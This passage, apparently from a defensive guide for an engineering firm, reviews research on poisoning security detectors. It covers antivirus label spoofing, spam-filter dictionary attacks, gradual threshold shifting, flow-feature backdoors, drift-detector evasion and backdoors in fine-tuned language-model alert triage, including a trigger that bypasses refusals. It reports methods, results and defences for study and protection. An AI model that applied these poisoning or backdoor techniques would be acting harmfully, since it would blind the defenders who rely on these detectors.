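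Shapira and colleagues also tested a check that takes little compute. After each retraining, they ran the new model on 20 samples from each of 234 malware families and raised an alarm if detection of any family had dropped by more than 20 percentage points. The check caught about 99% of attacks meant to hide a whole family without a trigger, but almost none of the attacks on single files. A stricter threshold of five points caught 73% of the single-file attacks on the decision trees but raised false alarms 70% of the time. The check would probably miss Jigsaw Puzzle as well, because that backdoor doesn't affect detection of family members without the trigger, though neither paper tests the combination.

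### Wrong labels from antivirus engines

The attackers described so far had to accept whatever label the engines gave their files. If they can influence that label, they are no longer subject to the "label limit" in NIST's taxonomy, even without access to the victim's labelling system.

Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, demonstrate this on Android with a method called AndroVenom. Antivirus engines recognise many threats by signatures, such as a known byte pattern or the fingerprint of a known file. AndroVenom puts a tiny known malicious file inside a harmless app, where it never does anything. The engines correctly detect the file, but the whole app is then labelled malicious even though it is still harmless.

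The researchers uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal, and engines flagged all of them, with an average of 13 out of 62 engines flagging each app. As a control, they uploaded 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and repacked without adding anything, and no engine flagged any of these. They had the 160 altered apps deleted from VirusTotal afterwards and simulated the poisoning on their own dataset of about 40,000 apps.

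In these simulations, an attacker could damage the whole detector or make it flag one chosen app. Damaging the whole detector took a fair amount of data. With 1% of the training set mislabelled, the detection rate at a 0.1% false positive rate fell from 55% to 43% for a neural network but only from 85% to 84% for boosted decision trees.

Turning the detectors against one app took much less poisoned data. The researchers planted five slightly different copies of TikTok labelled as malicious, which made up 0.015% of the training set. At a false positive rate of 1%, four of the five detectors then always flagged the genuine app, and the neural network did so in 80% of runs. At 0.1%, the results varied widely. Five copies had no effect on the boosted trees, and even 1,000 had none on the linear classifier, while two detectors using other features still flagged TikTok in 80% to 90% of runs. A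 firm that sets a strict threshold to spare its analysts false alarms may gain some protection against this attack, depending on the model.

AndroVenom relies on placing the malicious file in a part of the app that the detectors' feature extraction ignores, so Lan and colleagues suggest including that part among the features as a defence. AndroVenom only makes harmless apps look malicious, while an attacker would usually prefer to make malicious apps look harmless.

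Yang, Wang and colleagues remove both restrictions for Windows programs with an attack called Bi-Iocane. An antivirus engine may base its verdict on a short byte pattern, whereas a learning-based detector computes features from large parts of the file. A small change can therefore add or destroy that pattern while barely changing the features. Malware altered this way gets a harmless label, but its features still resemble those of the original. The attacker uploads the altered file with many slight variants, and a detector trained on them learns to label the original harmless too.

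This attack needs no trigger. The target is the original file, so the attacker can release existing malware unchanged. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the detector and only has to submit files to the labelling service and read the verdicts.

The researchers first tested 13 antivirus engines one at a time. On average, they turned 91% of malicious verdicts into harmless ones by changing about nine bytes in a million. They also got ten of the engines to flag harmless programs as malicious, with an average success rate of 86% across those ten.

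They then combined the 13 engines into a stand-in for VirusTotal that labelled a file harmless only if every engine agreed. They chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless targets from a collection of 241,070 programs, about half of them malicious, and planted between 5 and 100 altered files for each target. The eight detectors they trained on the resulting data used six kinds of features, including raw bytes, program structure and images made from the files. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with labels from Microsoft Defender alone.

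| Planted files per target | Poisoning rate per target | Poisoning rate for all 60 targets | Success with Defender's labels | Success with 13 engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.220% | 64.58% | 56.25% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.404% | 79.79% | 70.42% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.955% | 90.63% | 82.08% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.874% | 94.79% | 83.33% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.711% | 97.92% | 92.08% |

Using 13 engines instead of one lowered the success rate only slightly. With 100 planted files per target, the detectors passed 96.66% of the malicious targets and flagged 87.50% of the harmless ones.

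The 0.06% in the last row is the share of the training set poisoned for each target. The researchers attacked all 60 targets at once, so 3.7% of the training set was poisoned in total. They also ran the attack on single targets, with one malicious program (WannaCry) and one harmless one (part of Kaspersky's antivirus software). In those tests only 0.06% of the training set was poisoned, and all eight detectors misjudged both files. These results support the lower figure, but they cover only two files.

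Ordinary testing would hardly have revealed the attack, because the average F1 score on clean files fell by at most 0.15 percentage points, from 97.43% to 97.28%. The F1 score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

Six existing defences did little better. Five remove suspicious training samples, and the sixth trains several models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. With the 13-engine labels and 100 planted files per target, they reduced the attack's average success rate from 92.08% to between 82.14% and 86.67%. The five filters discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class, more than the 3.7% the attacker had planted, so a filter that ranked the files perfectly could have removed nearly all of them. The best result was on one image-based detector, where a filter cut the success rate from 100% to 55%. The researchers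 explain that such defences look for samples that stand out, whereas the planted files resemble normal ones.

The real VirusTotal was harder to fool than the stand-in. The researchers uploaded 30 altered harmless programs and 30 altered malicious ones. Average detections of the harmless programs rose from 0 to 25.90, well past the common threshold of ten. Average detections of the malware fell from 52.40 to 29.43, still enough for most dataset builders to label it malicious. The researchers estimate that altering a file for all of the roughly 70 engines would change only about 0.063% of it, but they haven't shown that this would work. The evidence is therefore stronger for mislabelling harmless software than for complete evasion, which remains possible.

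The training results also assume that the victim adds every planted file to its training set without checking where it came from, filtering out duplicates or scanning it again. The researchers trained each detector from scratch, so the results could differ for a firm that fine-tunes an existing one. They used only Windows programs of up to one megabyte.

### What to check before accepting a file

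Yang, Wang and colleagues propose three measures for dataset builders, which a firm can also apply to anything it takes from a feed. They haven't tested any of the measures, but some of the published numbers help in judging what each could achieve.

1. Record the provenance of each file and keep public uploads apart from files obtained from trusted sources.
2. Group files that are nearly identical, and limit how many from each group enter the training set or how much weight they get.
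3. Hold back files whose labels are disputed, close to the threshold or have suddenly changed, until someone has examined them by other means, such as running them in a sandbox.

Provenance records help the firm trace an attacker's other files and also let it place less trust in public uploads. For each file, the firm would want the date of the first upload and every engine's verdict at each scan, because a final label of "malicious" doesn't show whether 11 or 60 engines agreed.

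Bi-Iocane and AndroVenom both plant many slight variants of one file, which a firm can address by limiting how many near-duplicates it accepts. As a rough estimate from the table above, an attacker could still expect a success rate of about 70% against the 13-engine labels if the firm accepted ten files from each group, and about 56% if it accepted five. Five copies were also enough against TikTok. A limit of one or two seems more sensible, though neither study tried so few. It should do the detector little harm, because nearly identical files add little information. If a group contains a copy from the developer's own website, the firm should keep that one.

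An attacker could respond to the limit by making the variants less alike. The limit would also do little against Severi's backdoor or Jigsaw Puzzle, because their planted files can be different programs that share only the trigger.

Excluding files with disputed labels could have kept out most of the files that the researchers uploaded to VirusTotal. For example, the firm could accept a file as malicious only if it has at least 40 detections, as EMBER does, and as harmless only if it has none. This rule would typically have excluded the altered harmless programs, which averaged about 26 detections, the altered malware, which averaged about 29, and AndroVenom's apps, which had 13. If four detections were enough to label a file malicious, the altered harmless programs would have entered the training set as malware.

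New malware also falls into a wide gap because few engines recognise it at first, yet these are the samples a detector needs most. The firm could hold files in the gap for a few weeks and scan them again. It needs a second scan anyway, since it can't notice a sudden change in a label it has looked up only once.

Lan and colleagues suggest two further checks. An altered app loses its developer's digital signature, so antivirus companies could keep a list of original signatures and avoid flagging known apps. Dataset builders could also look for files with nearly identical features but conflicting labels. The team tested a related method, which compares each file's label with those of its nearest neighbours, and it mostly failed. The planted copies lie close together and all carry the same wrong label, so their labels match those of their neighbours. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack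 on TikTok still succeeded in at least 90% of runs on every detector. At 0.1%, the method could stop the attack completely on three detectors, but their malware detection rates fell from 87% to 69% for the boosted trees, and from 63% to 15% and from 56% to 9% for the two detectors using other features. Limiting near-duplicates first might make the comparison more useful, because fewer planted copies would remain to match each other.

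| Check | Attack it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recording provenance | All, mainly by making removal easier | Proposed only |
| Limiting near-duplicates | Bi-Iocane, AndroVenom | Proposed; attacks succeed less often with fewer planted files |
| Holding disputed or changed labels | Bi-Iocane, AndroVenom | Proposed; detection counts on VirusTotal suggest it would help |
| List of developers' signatures | AndroVenom | Proposed only |
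| Comparing labels with nearest neighbours | AndroVenom | Tested; mostly failed |
| Removing outliers | Severi's backdoor, Bi-Iocane | Tested; worked only against conspicuous triggers |
| Retesting each malware family | Poisoning that hides a whole family | Tested; about 99% caught, but almost no attacks on single files |

The engineering firm buys its feed, so it depends on the supplier for much of this. Before it renews the contract, it should ask whether each file came from a public upload, when it first appeared and what each engine reported. If the supplier delivers only a file and a final label, the firm can still group near-duplicates and check signatures, but would have to look up the other details for every file.

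An organisation can also keep clean copies of the programs it can't work without, such as its design software, and run each new model on them before release. Label spoofing makes a detector misjudge the original file, so this test would reveal an attack on any of those programs.

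## Retraining on the organisation's own traffic and verdicts

The engineering firm's other four sources are its own records: alerts with their log entries, its analysts' verdicts, the mail employees report and the night-time company's verdicts. No supplier handles these data before the firm does. But the firm's models determine which events the analysts see, so this month's models affect next month's training data.

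### How verdicts become the next model

On an ordinary day, the detector misses ten attacks and raises 1,090 alerts. The triage model closes 902 of these, two of them wrongly. Analysts review the remaining 188, of which 88 are real attacks, and the next triage model learns from their verdicts. The ten attacks that the detector missed and the two that the triage model closed never get a correct label unless someone discovers them another way. The selection also distorts the training set, because real attacks make up 47% of the alerts that analysts review but only 8% of the alerts that the next model will classify. Analysts also no longer see the alerts that the model closes, such as the one about the nightly backup. The firm therefore has to keep older verdicts in the training set, or the next model may forget them.

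The firm could avoid this by treating the model's own closures as labels, which researchers call pseudo-labels. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists pseudo-labelling among the known ways to update an intrusion detector when verdicts are scarce, along with retraining from scratch on each new batch and continuing to train the existing weights. At the firm, pseudo-labels would add about 27,000 samples a month, including 60 real attacks that the model had labelled harmless and no analyst had checked. An attacker who got one intrusion past the triage model would then help train the next model to close similar alerts.

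An outsider can influence retraining just by sending network traffic or email. Connection attempts cause alerts that analysts correctly close, and those verdicts become training data. Junk mail becomes training data for the mail filter. Some detectors learn what normal traffic looks like without labels, and an outsider's traffic counts as normal if it causes no alarm. An insider, or an intruder with an analyst's account, can also choose or change the labels.

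### Spam that teaches a filter to block good mail

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) that an outsider can poison a spam filter's training data without changing the labels. They attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time, and assumed that an organisation retrained it regularly, for example weekly, on everyone's mail. The attack messages were spam and were correctly labelled as spam in the training set. The attacker wanted the filter to block so much legitimate mail that people would switch it off.

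SpamBayes gives each word a score. If s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that contain it, the raw score is

s / (s + h).

Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and the word "tender" appears in five spam messages and 50 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09, which counts towards "legitimate". If an attacker sends 101 spam messages that all contain the word, the score rises to 0.68. SpamBayes combines the scores of up to 150 informative words into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, it labels a message legitimate up to 0.15, spam above 0.9 and "unsure" in between.

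An attacker who doesn't know which words the organisation uses can fill messages with a broad vocabulary. The researchers put the 90,000 most common words from a collection of newsgroup postings in each attack message. Adding 101 of these messages to 10,000 ordinary ones, a poisoning rate of 1%, caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The poisoning rate understates the scale of the attack because the messages were so long. At 2%, they contained 6.4 times as many words as the rest of the training set, so a limit on message length would have made this version of the attack much harder.

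A focused attack needs fewer words. In the researchers' example, a contractor tries to stop a customer from receiving competitors' bids by sending spam that contains the competitors' names and products. In their test, an attacker sent 300 messages to a 5,000-message inbox and guessed only 30% of the words in the target message. The filter's verdict on the target changed in 60% of cases, though the researchers tried only 20 targets.

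One of the team's two proposed defences, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), trains a small filter with and without each new message and discards the message if it makes the filter noticeably worse at classifying 50 other messages. In the test, RONI caught every dictionary-attack message and discarded none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the focused attack because that attack targets a future message and may barely change the verdicts on old ones.

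The other defence recalculates the two cut-off scores after each training run. This stopped the filter from classifying legitimate mail as spam, but at a poisoning rate of 1%, nearly all the real spam was labelled "unsure", so users would still have to sort it themselves.

### A threshold that moves a little every week

An attacker who wants to evade a detector, rather than make it useless, can shift the baseline it uses for normal traffic. Suppose the firm measures how much data its design server sends out each hour. In a normal week, the mean is 100 megabytes and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the readings vary, is 10. The detector raises an alarm when a reading is more than three standard deviations above the mean, which is anything over 130 megabytes. Every Sunday, it recalculates the mean and standard deviation from the past week's readings, leaving out any that caused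 an alarm.

An intruder adds traffic during some hours of the week, bringing the reading up to the current threshold but never above it. If these hours make up a share p of the week and lie e megabytes above the normal mean, the next threshold is

100 + pe + 3√(100(1 − p) + p(1 − p)e²).

| Number of retrainings | Intruder uses 5% of hours | 10% of hours | 20% of hours | 20% of hours, threshold based on medians |
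|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 1 | 137 | 142 | 151 | 145 |
| 2 | 140 | 152 | 177 | 145 |
| 3 | 141 | 160 | 211 | 145 |
| 4 | 142 | 167 | 259 | 145 |

An intruder using 20% of the hours, about 34 a week, doubles the threshold in four weeks without triggering an alarm. With 5%, the threshold stops rising at about 142. Once e is large, each retraining multiplies it by roughly p + 3√(p(1 − p)), where p is the intruder's share of the hours. This factor equals 1 when p is 10%, and above that share the threshold rises faster every week.

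The last column replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with 1.486 times the median distance from the median. The intruder's readings still move the threshold once, but making them larger does not move it further. This protection holds only while most of the readings are genuine.

Researchers have worked out similar limits for more complicated detectors. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives bounds on what a poisoning attacker can achieve against a detector that compares new data with the centre of past data. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the smallest number of planted samples an attacker would need against three common methods. Before any attack, a firm could use such estimates to judge whether a detector is worth retraining on data that outsiders can influence.

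### Gradual poisoning of a traffic detector

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) tested this kind of attack on a detector for backbone networks, the large networks that carry traffic between cities. It used measurements taken every five minutes in 2004 from Abilene, a US research network. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which a set of measurements varies most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so four directions captured most of the variation. The detector raised an alarm when the residual, the part of the traffic that these directions did not explain, was too large.

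The attacker in the study controls a router or some customers' machines at one entry point to the network and plans a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic. For a week beforehand, the attacker sends extra traffic along the route of the planned flood, adding most when the link is already busy. PCA finds the directions in which traffic varies most, so the extra traffic turns one of them towards that route. When the flood comes, the detector classes much of it as normal variation.

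Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods. When the attacker raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%. An attacker who could see the whole network, including its future traffic, would have raised that to 38%, but the researchers included this case only to find the limits of the attack. In an earlier abstract, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), the same team reported that having PCA use more directions didn't help.

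The detector retrained every week, so the attacker could also spread the poisoning over several weeks. The team called this a Boiling Frog attack. When poisoned traffic grew by 5% a week, the detector missed half of all floods after three weeks, and at 15% a week it missed more than 70%. To make it miss half in a single week, the attacker needed an increase of about 18%. Before each retraining, the detector removed any traffic it flagged as abnormal, but on the slower schedules this removed only about 5% of the added traffic. On the fastest schedule it removed more at first, but the share fell to about 5% after about a month of poisoned training.

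These multi-week results come from simulated traffic whose general pattern stayed the same from week to week. The team simulated it because the real traffic changed too much over six months for the detector to work reliably, even without an attacker. On a real network, an attacker might therefore find gradual poisoning less predictable, but the defender would also find it harder to tell from ordinary changes in traffic.

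The proposed defence, also called ANTIDOTE, applies the idea in the last column of the table to the whole network. It looks for directions with the largest median-based spread instead of the largest variance, and sets its alarm threshold from medians as well. The team reports that it performed about as well as ordinary PCA on clean data and much better on poisoned data. Such a defence requires little from the firm, since it changes how the detector calculates "normal" and adds no work for analysts.

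### A backdoor from ten flows in a million

Labelled training data allow a more selective attack. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted backdoors in a neural network that classifies network flows. They used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset with more than 80 features per flow. The backdoor made the network classify attacks as harmless if they carried the trigger, a change to one or two features such as the total time between packets.

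The main result is a backdoor that works with 0.001% of the training data poisoned, or ten flows per million. If each of the engineering firm's million daily events were a flow, that would be ten a day or 300 a month, which one computer could produce in minutes. But the success rate at that level depends on the trigger and the kind of attack. The team reports near-maximum average success for timing features at very low poisoning rates, but gives lower exact figures for brute-force attacks, in which someone tries many passwords.

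| Poisoning rate | Flows per million | Success rate, brute-force attacks | Success rate after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 50 | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 100 | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 500 | 100% | 1% |

Fifty flows per million is still very few, and in the test with two timing features, accuracy on clean data stayed at about 97%. The main doubt is whether an outsider could plant them. The researchers altered records in a finished dataset, whereas a real attacker would have to produce the right values through live connections and get them labelled in a way that helps the attack. A sender can easily pause between packets but has less control over how quickly the firm's servers reply.

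To find the trigger, the team proposes comparing the suspect model with a clean one:

1. Take flows that the model classifies as attacks. For each feature, find the smallest change that makes most of them (80%, for example) pass as harmless.
2. Train a baseline model of the same design on a small set of trusted data, using distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's behaviour.
3. Repeat the search on the baseline model.
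4. Rank the features by how much the two models differ, both in the size of the change needed and in how often it works.

The comparison is necessary because clean models are also very sensitive to some features. When the trigger was the rate of packets coming back from the server, a search of the poisoned model alone ranked that feature 21st, while the comparison ranked it first with a score of 0.986. Flow duration also ranked first when it was the trigger, scoring 1.070 against 0.667 for the next feature. But when the trigger was the time between returning packets, that feature ranked second at 0.889, behind a feature at 0.914 that was not the trigger. An analyst should therefore check several of the top features, not just the first.

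Once the firm has identified the trigger, it could remove the matching flows and retrain the model. If it no longer has the training data, it could disable the neurons that respond most to the trigger and fine-tune the model on clean data. The last column of the table shows the results of this second method. The researchers are not sure why the 26% result occurred at the lowest poisoning rate that had produced a perfect attack.

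The team tested one dataset and one type of model, and its published rankings cover only triggers in a single feature. The method also takes extra computing time, though the team considers it suitable for offline checks during periodic retraining. The firm would need trusted flows for the baseline and can't assume that last month's traffic is clean.

### Attacks on drift detectors

Malware changes, so a firm also has to decide when its classifier is out of date. Drift detectors help by flagging new files that differ from the training data. Analysts examine the most unusual ones, and the firm adds them to the next training set. An attacker then has to get malware past the classifier and also keep it from looking unusual enough for analysts to examine.

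Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested attacks on both at once. They used two drift detectors:

- CADE uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each file's features into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct the original from them. Files of the same class end up close together, and CADE considers a file unusual if it is unexpectedly far from the centre of every class.
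- Transcendent draws a boundary between malware and harmless files. It considers a file typical of a class if it is far on that class's side of the boundary compared with the training files.

In most experiments, a month's new files comprised about 6,200 Windows programs or 4,100 Android apps, and analysts could examine 500 of them. The attacker knew 10% of the original training data and trained stand-in models on it. The researchers looked for one set of feature changes that would work on any malware. They allowed only increases in feature values, because removing things from a program is more likely to break it than adding them.

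Larger changes generally worked better against the classifier alone. On Windows programs, the smallest changes got 77.7% to 79.1% of malware through, and the largest got 95.6% to 100% through. With CADE added, success could fall as the changes grew. Very large feature values produced files unlike anything in the training data, so the autoencoder placed them far from the centre of the harmless class and CADE put them on the analysts' list.

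Large changes designed to fool an ordinary classifier worked better against Transcendent than against CADE, because a file far from the centre of the harmless class can also be far from the boundary, which Transcendent rates as typical. The attacks worked even better when Transcendent used the malware classifier's internal measurements instead of an autoencoder's.

In the poisoning experiments, the attacker planted correctly labelled harmless files with a trigger, as in Severi's attack. Against the classifier alone, 100 planted Windows programs were enough for success rates of 87.1% to 100%, and adding more did not weaken the attack. Against drift detectors with an autoencoder, more planted files could make the attack less successful. The autoencoder has to keep files distinct to reconstruct them, and there is limited room near the centre of the harmless class. In one case, going from 100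 to 1,000 planted files raised the average distance between that centre and files with the trigger from 1.15 to 2.33. A larger autoencoder didn't show the same increase on Windows programs.

This gives the firm some protection against a careless attacker, but a careful one can use smaller changes and fewer files. The experiment also assumed that the attacker supplied every file added to the training set, which isolates the effect of poisoning but wouldn't happen in practice. The more useful lesson for the firm is that a drift detector gives attackers a way into the training set. If the firm adds the files that look most unusual, an attacker can make harmless files look unusual so that analysts label them and pass them on for training.

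### Choosing a schedule

Retraining less often slows gradual poisoning. In the threshold example, the intruder needed four retrainings to double the limit, which would take four weeks on a weekly schedule but four months on a monthly one. The firm would have more time to notice, though a patient intruder would still double the limit eventually.

Retraining less often means the detector learns about new attacks later. Suppose the firm's detector loses one percentage point of its detection rate for every week since its newest training data. With 100 malicious events a day and retraining every four weeks, it would miss about 42 more attacks over those four weeks, on top of the 280 it would miss without any decline. Retraining every eight weeks would add 196 missed attacks over eight weeks, compared with 84 if the firm retrained every four. The real rate of decline could be much lower or higher,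 and the firm should measure it by running old models on recent confirmed attacks.

On these assumptions, quarantining new data before training on them causes even more misses. Holding all data for four weeks keeps the model four weeks further behind and raises the additional misses from 42 to 154 every four weeks. Most of this loss comes from delaying examples of new attacks, so the firm could train on those sooner and hold back only the data that teach the model what to ignore.

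| Data | Wait before training | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks confirmed by an investigation | None, if the new model passes a test on legitimate mail and traffic | Not needed |
| "Harmless" verdicts | Four weeks | For the cases listed below |
| Traffic used to learn what is normal | Four weeks | Only if it differs noticeably from an older trusted period |
| Junk mail | One week, with a limit on message length | For messages full of the firm's project or suppliers' names |

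These waiting times are a starting point for an invented firm, and none of the experiments above tested a quarantine. The right length depends on how long the firm usually takes to discover that a closed alert was a real attack. If it corrects most such mistakes within three weeks, a four-week wait will keep most of them out of training. A quarantine does much less against clean-label attacks, because those labels will still be correct a month later. The test in the first row matters because even genuine malicious samples can do damage, as correctly labelled spam did in the SpamBayes attack. For an urgent threat, the firm can write a rule, which takes effect at once.

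Having a second analyst check every verdict would take almost 16 hours a day at five minutes each, a third of the team's time. The firm gets more from checking "harmless" verdicts when:

- someone changed the verdict after closing the alert;
- the alert is of a rare kind, so a few verdicts will have a large effect;
- many similar alerts came from the same source or within a short time;
- the night-time company closed an alert involving an important server.

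A second analyst is good at catching mistaken or dishonest verdicts. In a clean-label attack, however, both analysts will correctly agree that the alert is harmless, so they also need to see how many similar alerts have arrived and decide whether all of them belong in the training set.

Analysts should also check some automatically closed alerts, preferably those on which the new model and a much older one disagree. A random sample of 20 a day would find only about one of the 60 real attacks that the triage model wrongly closes each month.

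A fixed test set of trusted samples that the firm never trains on is the best protection against slow changes. The firm should compare each new model with both last month's model and the first one it trusted. In the threshold example, a test transfer of 200 megabytes would have triggered an alarm at the start but not after the third retraining. The test set would also reveal a dictionary attack on the mail filter if it included enough legitimate mail.

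A fixed test set can't reveal a backdoor if none of its samples contain the trigger, and its score may barely change after a narrow poisoning attack. If three of 1,000 malicious test alerts resemble the planned intrusion and the model misses all three, its detection rate falls by only 0.3 percentage points. After a year, a good score shows only that the model still recognises last year's attacks, so the firm needs to add newly confirmed attacks as a separate, dated group and keep the original samples unchanged for comparison.

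## Fine-tuning a language model to triage alerts

The engineering firm's triage model learns from the same verdicts as the firm's other detectors, so an attacker can poison it in the ways already described. It is also built on a language model that the firm downloaded. Anyone who chose that model's pretraining text, trained it or put it online could have added a backdoor before the firm fine-tuned it.

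### From alert to verdict

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To fine-tune one for triage, the firm writes out each past alert in a fixed format, with the user, the machine and the event, and adds the analyst's verdict as the answer. The loss for one example is

−ln p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the analyst's verdict. If p is 0.9, the loss is 0.11 and training changes little. If p is 0.1, the loss is 2.3 and training makes a much larger correction. A mislabelled attack often causes a large correction, because the model gives a high probability to "malicious" while the label reads "benign".

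If the firm also wants reasons, the answer includes an explanation and the loss covers every token of it. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, trained their models on the verdict alone. They cut the output down to two tokens, "1" for benign and "2" for malicious. The model computes a score for each, z₁ and z₂, and

p(benign) = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂).

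Training can change the verdict on one kind of alert by teaching the model to recognise that kind. It can also push every verdict towards "benign" by raising z₁ for all alerts, which is easier to learn than recognising one kind.

### Where the poison can enter

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) surveys attacks that take place before, during and after fine-tuning. For the firm, these would come through a downloaded base model, its own training examples and an adapter published by someone else, respectively.

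| Where poison enters | Who could put it there | Which part of the model holds it | How the firm removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning examples | Anyone who can cause alerts or change verdicts | The firm's own adapter | Retrain the adapter without the bad examples |
| Downloaded base model | Authors of web text used in training, or whoever trained, altered or repackaged the model | The original weights | Replace the base model and train a new adapter |
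| Shared adapter | Its publisher, or anyone who poisoned the publisher's data | The downloaded adapter | Delete the adapter, or restore the original base if the firm has merged the two |

An outsider who poisons the firm's data has to keep the number of planted samples low to avoid attention, but a dishonest model publisher does not. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a malicious model builder can poison much or even all of the training data, whereas researchers have mostly tested defences at poisoning rates of 5% or less. The paper therefore tests defences at high rates as well as low ones.

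### One hundred mislabelled alerts

Karlsen and Eilertsen's study is the most direct test of poisoning in alert triage. In their scenario, a security team at a critical infrastructure operator uses an open-weight model to sort alerts on its own premises. The team switches to a fine-tuned version of the model that scores better on a security benchmark, but someone has poisoned that version to dismiss every alert from a user called Alice.

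To test the idea, the researchers generated 1,000 synthetic alerts, 850 benign and 150 malicious. Each had a user's name, a label and a short text, such as a warning that Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, was running. They also made 200 malicious alerts with Alice as the user and labelled them all benign. They kept half of these for testing and added the other half to the clean alerts, which gave a dataset of 1,100 alerts, 9% of them poisoned.

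They then fine-tuned two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, once on the clean alerts and once on the poisoned set.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Accuracy on the validation set | Alice's malicious alerts passed as benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 17.3% | 0% |
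| Qwen3 4B | Clean | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that they created "a perfect, reliable backdoor" in both models. They also stress that the poisoned models scored about 4.5 times as high as the untuned ones. A team that compared only those two versions would choose the poisoned one.

### A backdoor or a collapse

The scores also fit a simpler explanation, which is that both poisoned models answered "benign" to every alert.

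The untuned Qwen3 never called any of Alice's alerts benign. If it also answered "malicious" to every alert in the validation set, its score of 17.3% is the share of malicious alerts in that set. A model that always answered "benign" would then score 82.7%, which is exactly what both poisoned models scored. The two models differ in size and design, so they are unlikely to have made the same number of mistakes by chance.

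The size of the validation set is unclear. The split described in the paper would leave 100 alerts, but no whole number out of 100 gives the reported 17.3%. A set of 150 alerts, 26 of them malicious, would fit every score in the table. In that case, the cleanly tuned Qwen3 classified 129 alerts correctly, only five more than a model that always answered "benign". Karlsen and Eilertsen attribute Qwen3's 71% error rate on Alice's alerts to a difficulty with those particular alerts, but a general tendency to answer "benign" would explain it equally well.

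The training data make such a collapse plausible. In the poisoned dataset, 950 of the 1,100 labels are "benign", so a model can match 86% of them by raising its "benign" score for all alerts, before it has learned anything about attacks. The planted alerts also make attacks harder to learn, because 100 of the 250 malicious alerts carry the wrong label and the model can fit those labels only by learning that the name matters.

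This is an inference from the published totals, because the paper doesn't break the results down by verdict. A selective backdoor is still possible if both models happened to make the same number of errors elsewhere.

Testing the poisoned model on malicious alerts from other users would show whether it has learned a backdoor or collapsed. The best test would change only the name in the alert text. A model with a backdoor would flag Mimikatz on Bob's computer but pass it on Alice's, while a collapsed model would pass both.

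*Rapid Poison* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for a classifier that screens queries to language models. The attack was meant to make the classifier flag harmless queries that mentioned ChatGPT, and the most precise version did so 98% of the time. That version also flagged 18.8% of similar queries about Claude, while other versions flagged between 47.5% and 70%. Testing only the ChatGPT queries would have made every version look more selective than it was.

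The two explanations carry different risks for the engineering firm. A collapsed triage model would close all 90 true alerts on its first day and analysts would notice the empty queue, whereas a selective backdoor would leave the queue looking normal and could go unnoticed for months. Because both explanations remain possible, the study doesn't yet show that 100 mislabelled alerts can create a hidden blind spot. Its warning about benchmarks holds either way, since a model that never raised an alarm would also have scored far above the untuned versions.

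Karlsen and Eilertsen acknowledge that their alerts were synthetic and all had the same structure. They recommend repeating the work on real security logs.

### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

The study tested only one amount of poisoned data, so it can't show how much an attacker needs. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on that question. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

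Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more training text, about 20 tokens per parameter in the main runs. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. Each contained ordinary text, a made-up keyword and then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the keyword.

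The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, and their share of the training data hardly mattered. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

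This result is only loosely connected to alert triage. Anthropic says it chose gibberish because it is easy to measure and appears without further training. Analysts would notice gibberish immediately, but a wrong verdict of "benign" looks the same as a correct one. A triage backdoor also has to outweigh the evidence of an attack in the alert, whereas producing gibberish doesn't require the model to override anything. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex behaviour or larger models.

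The team's fine-tuning experiments are closer to the firm's situation. They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the request ended with a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. As in triage, the model has to make a decision about each input, and the trigger reverses that decision. For every poisoned example, the team added a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal, so that the model would learn to tell the two apart.

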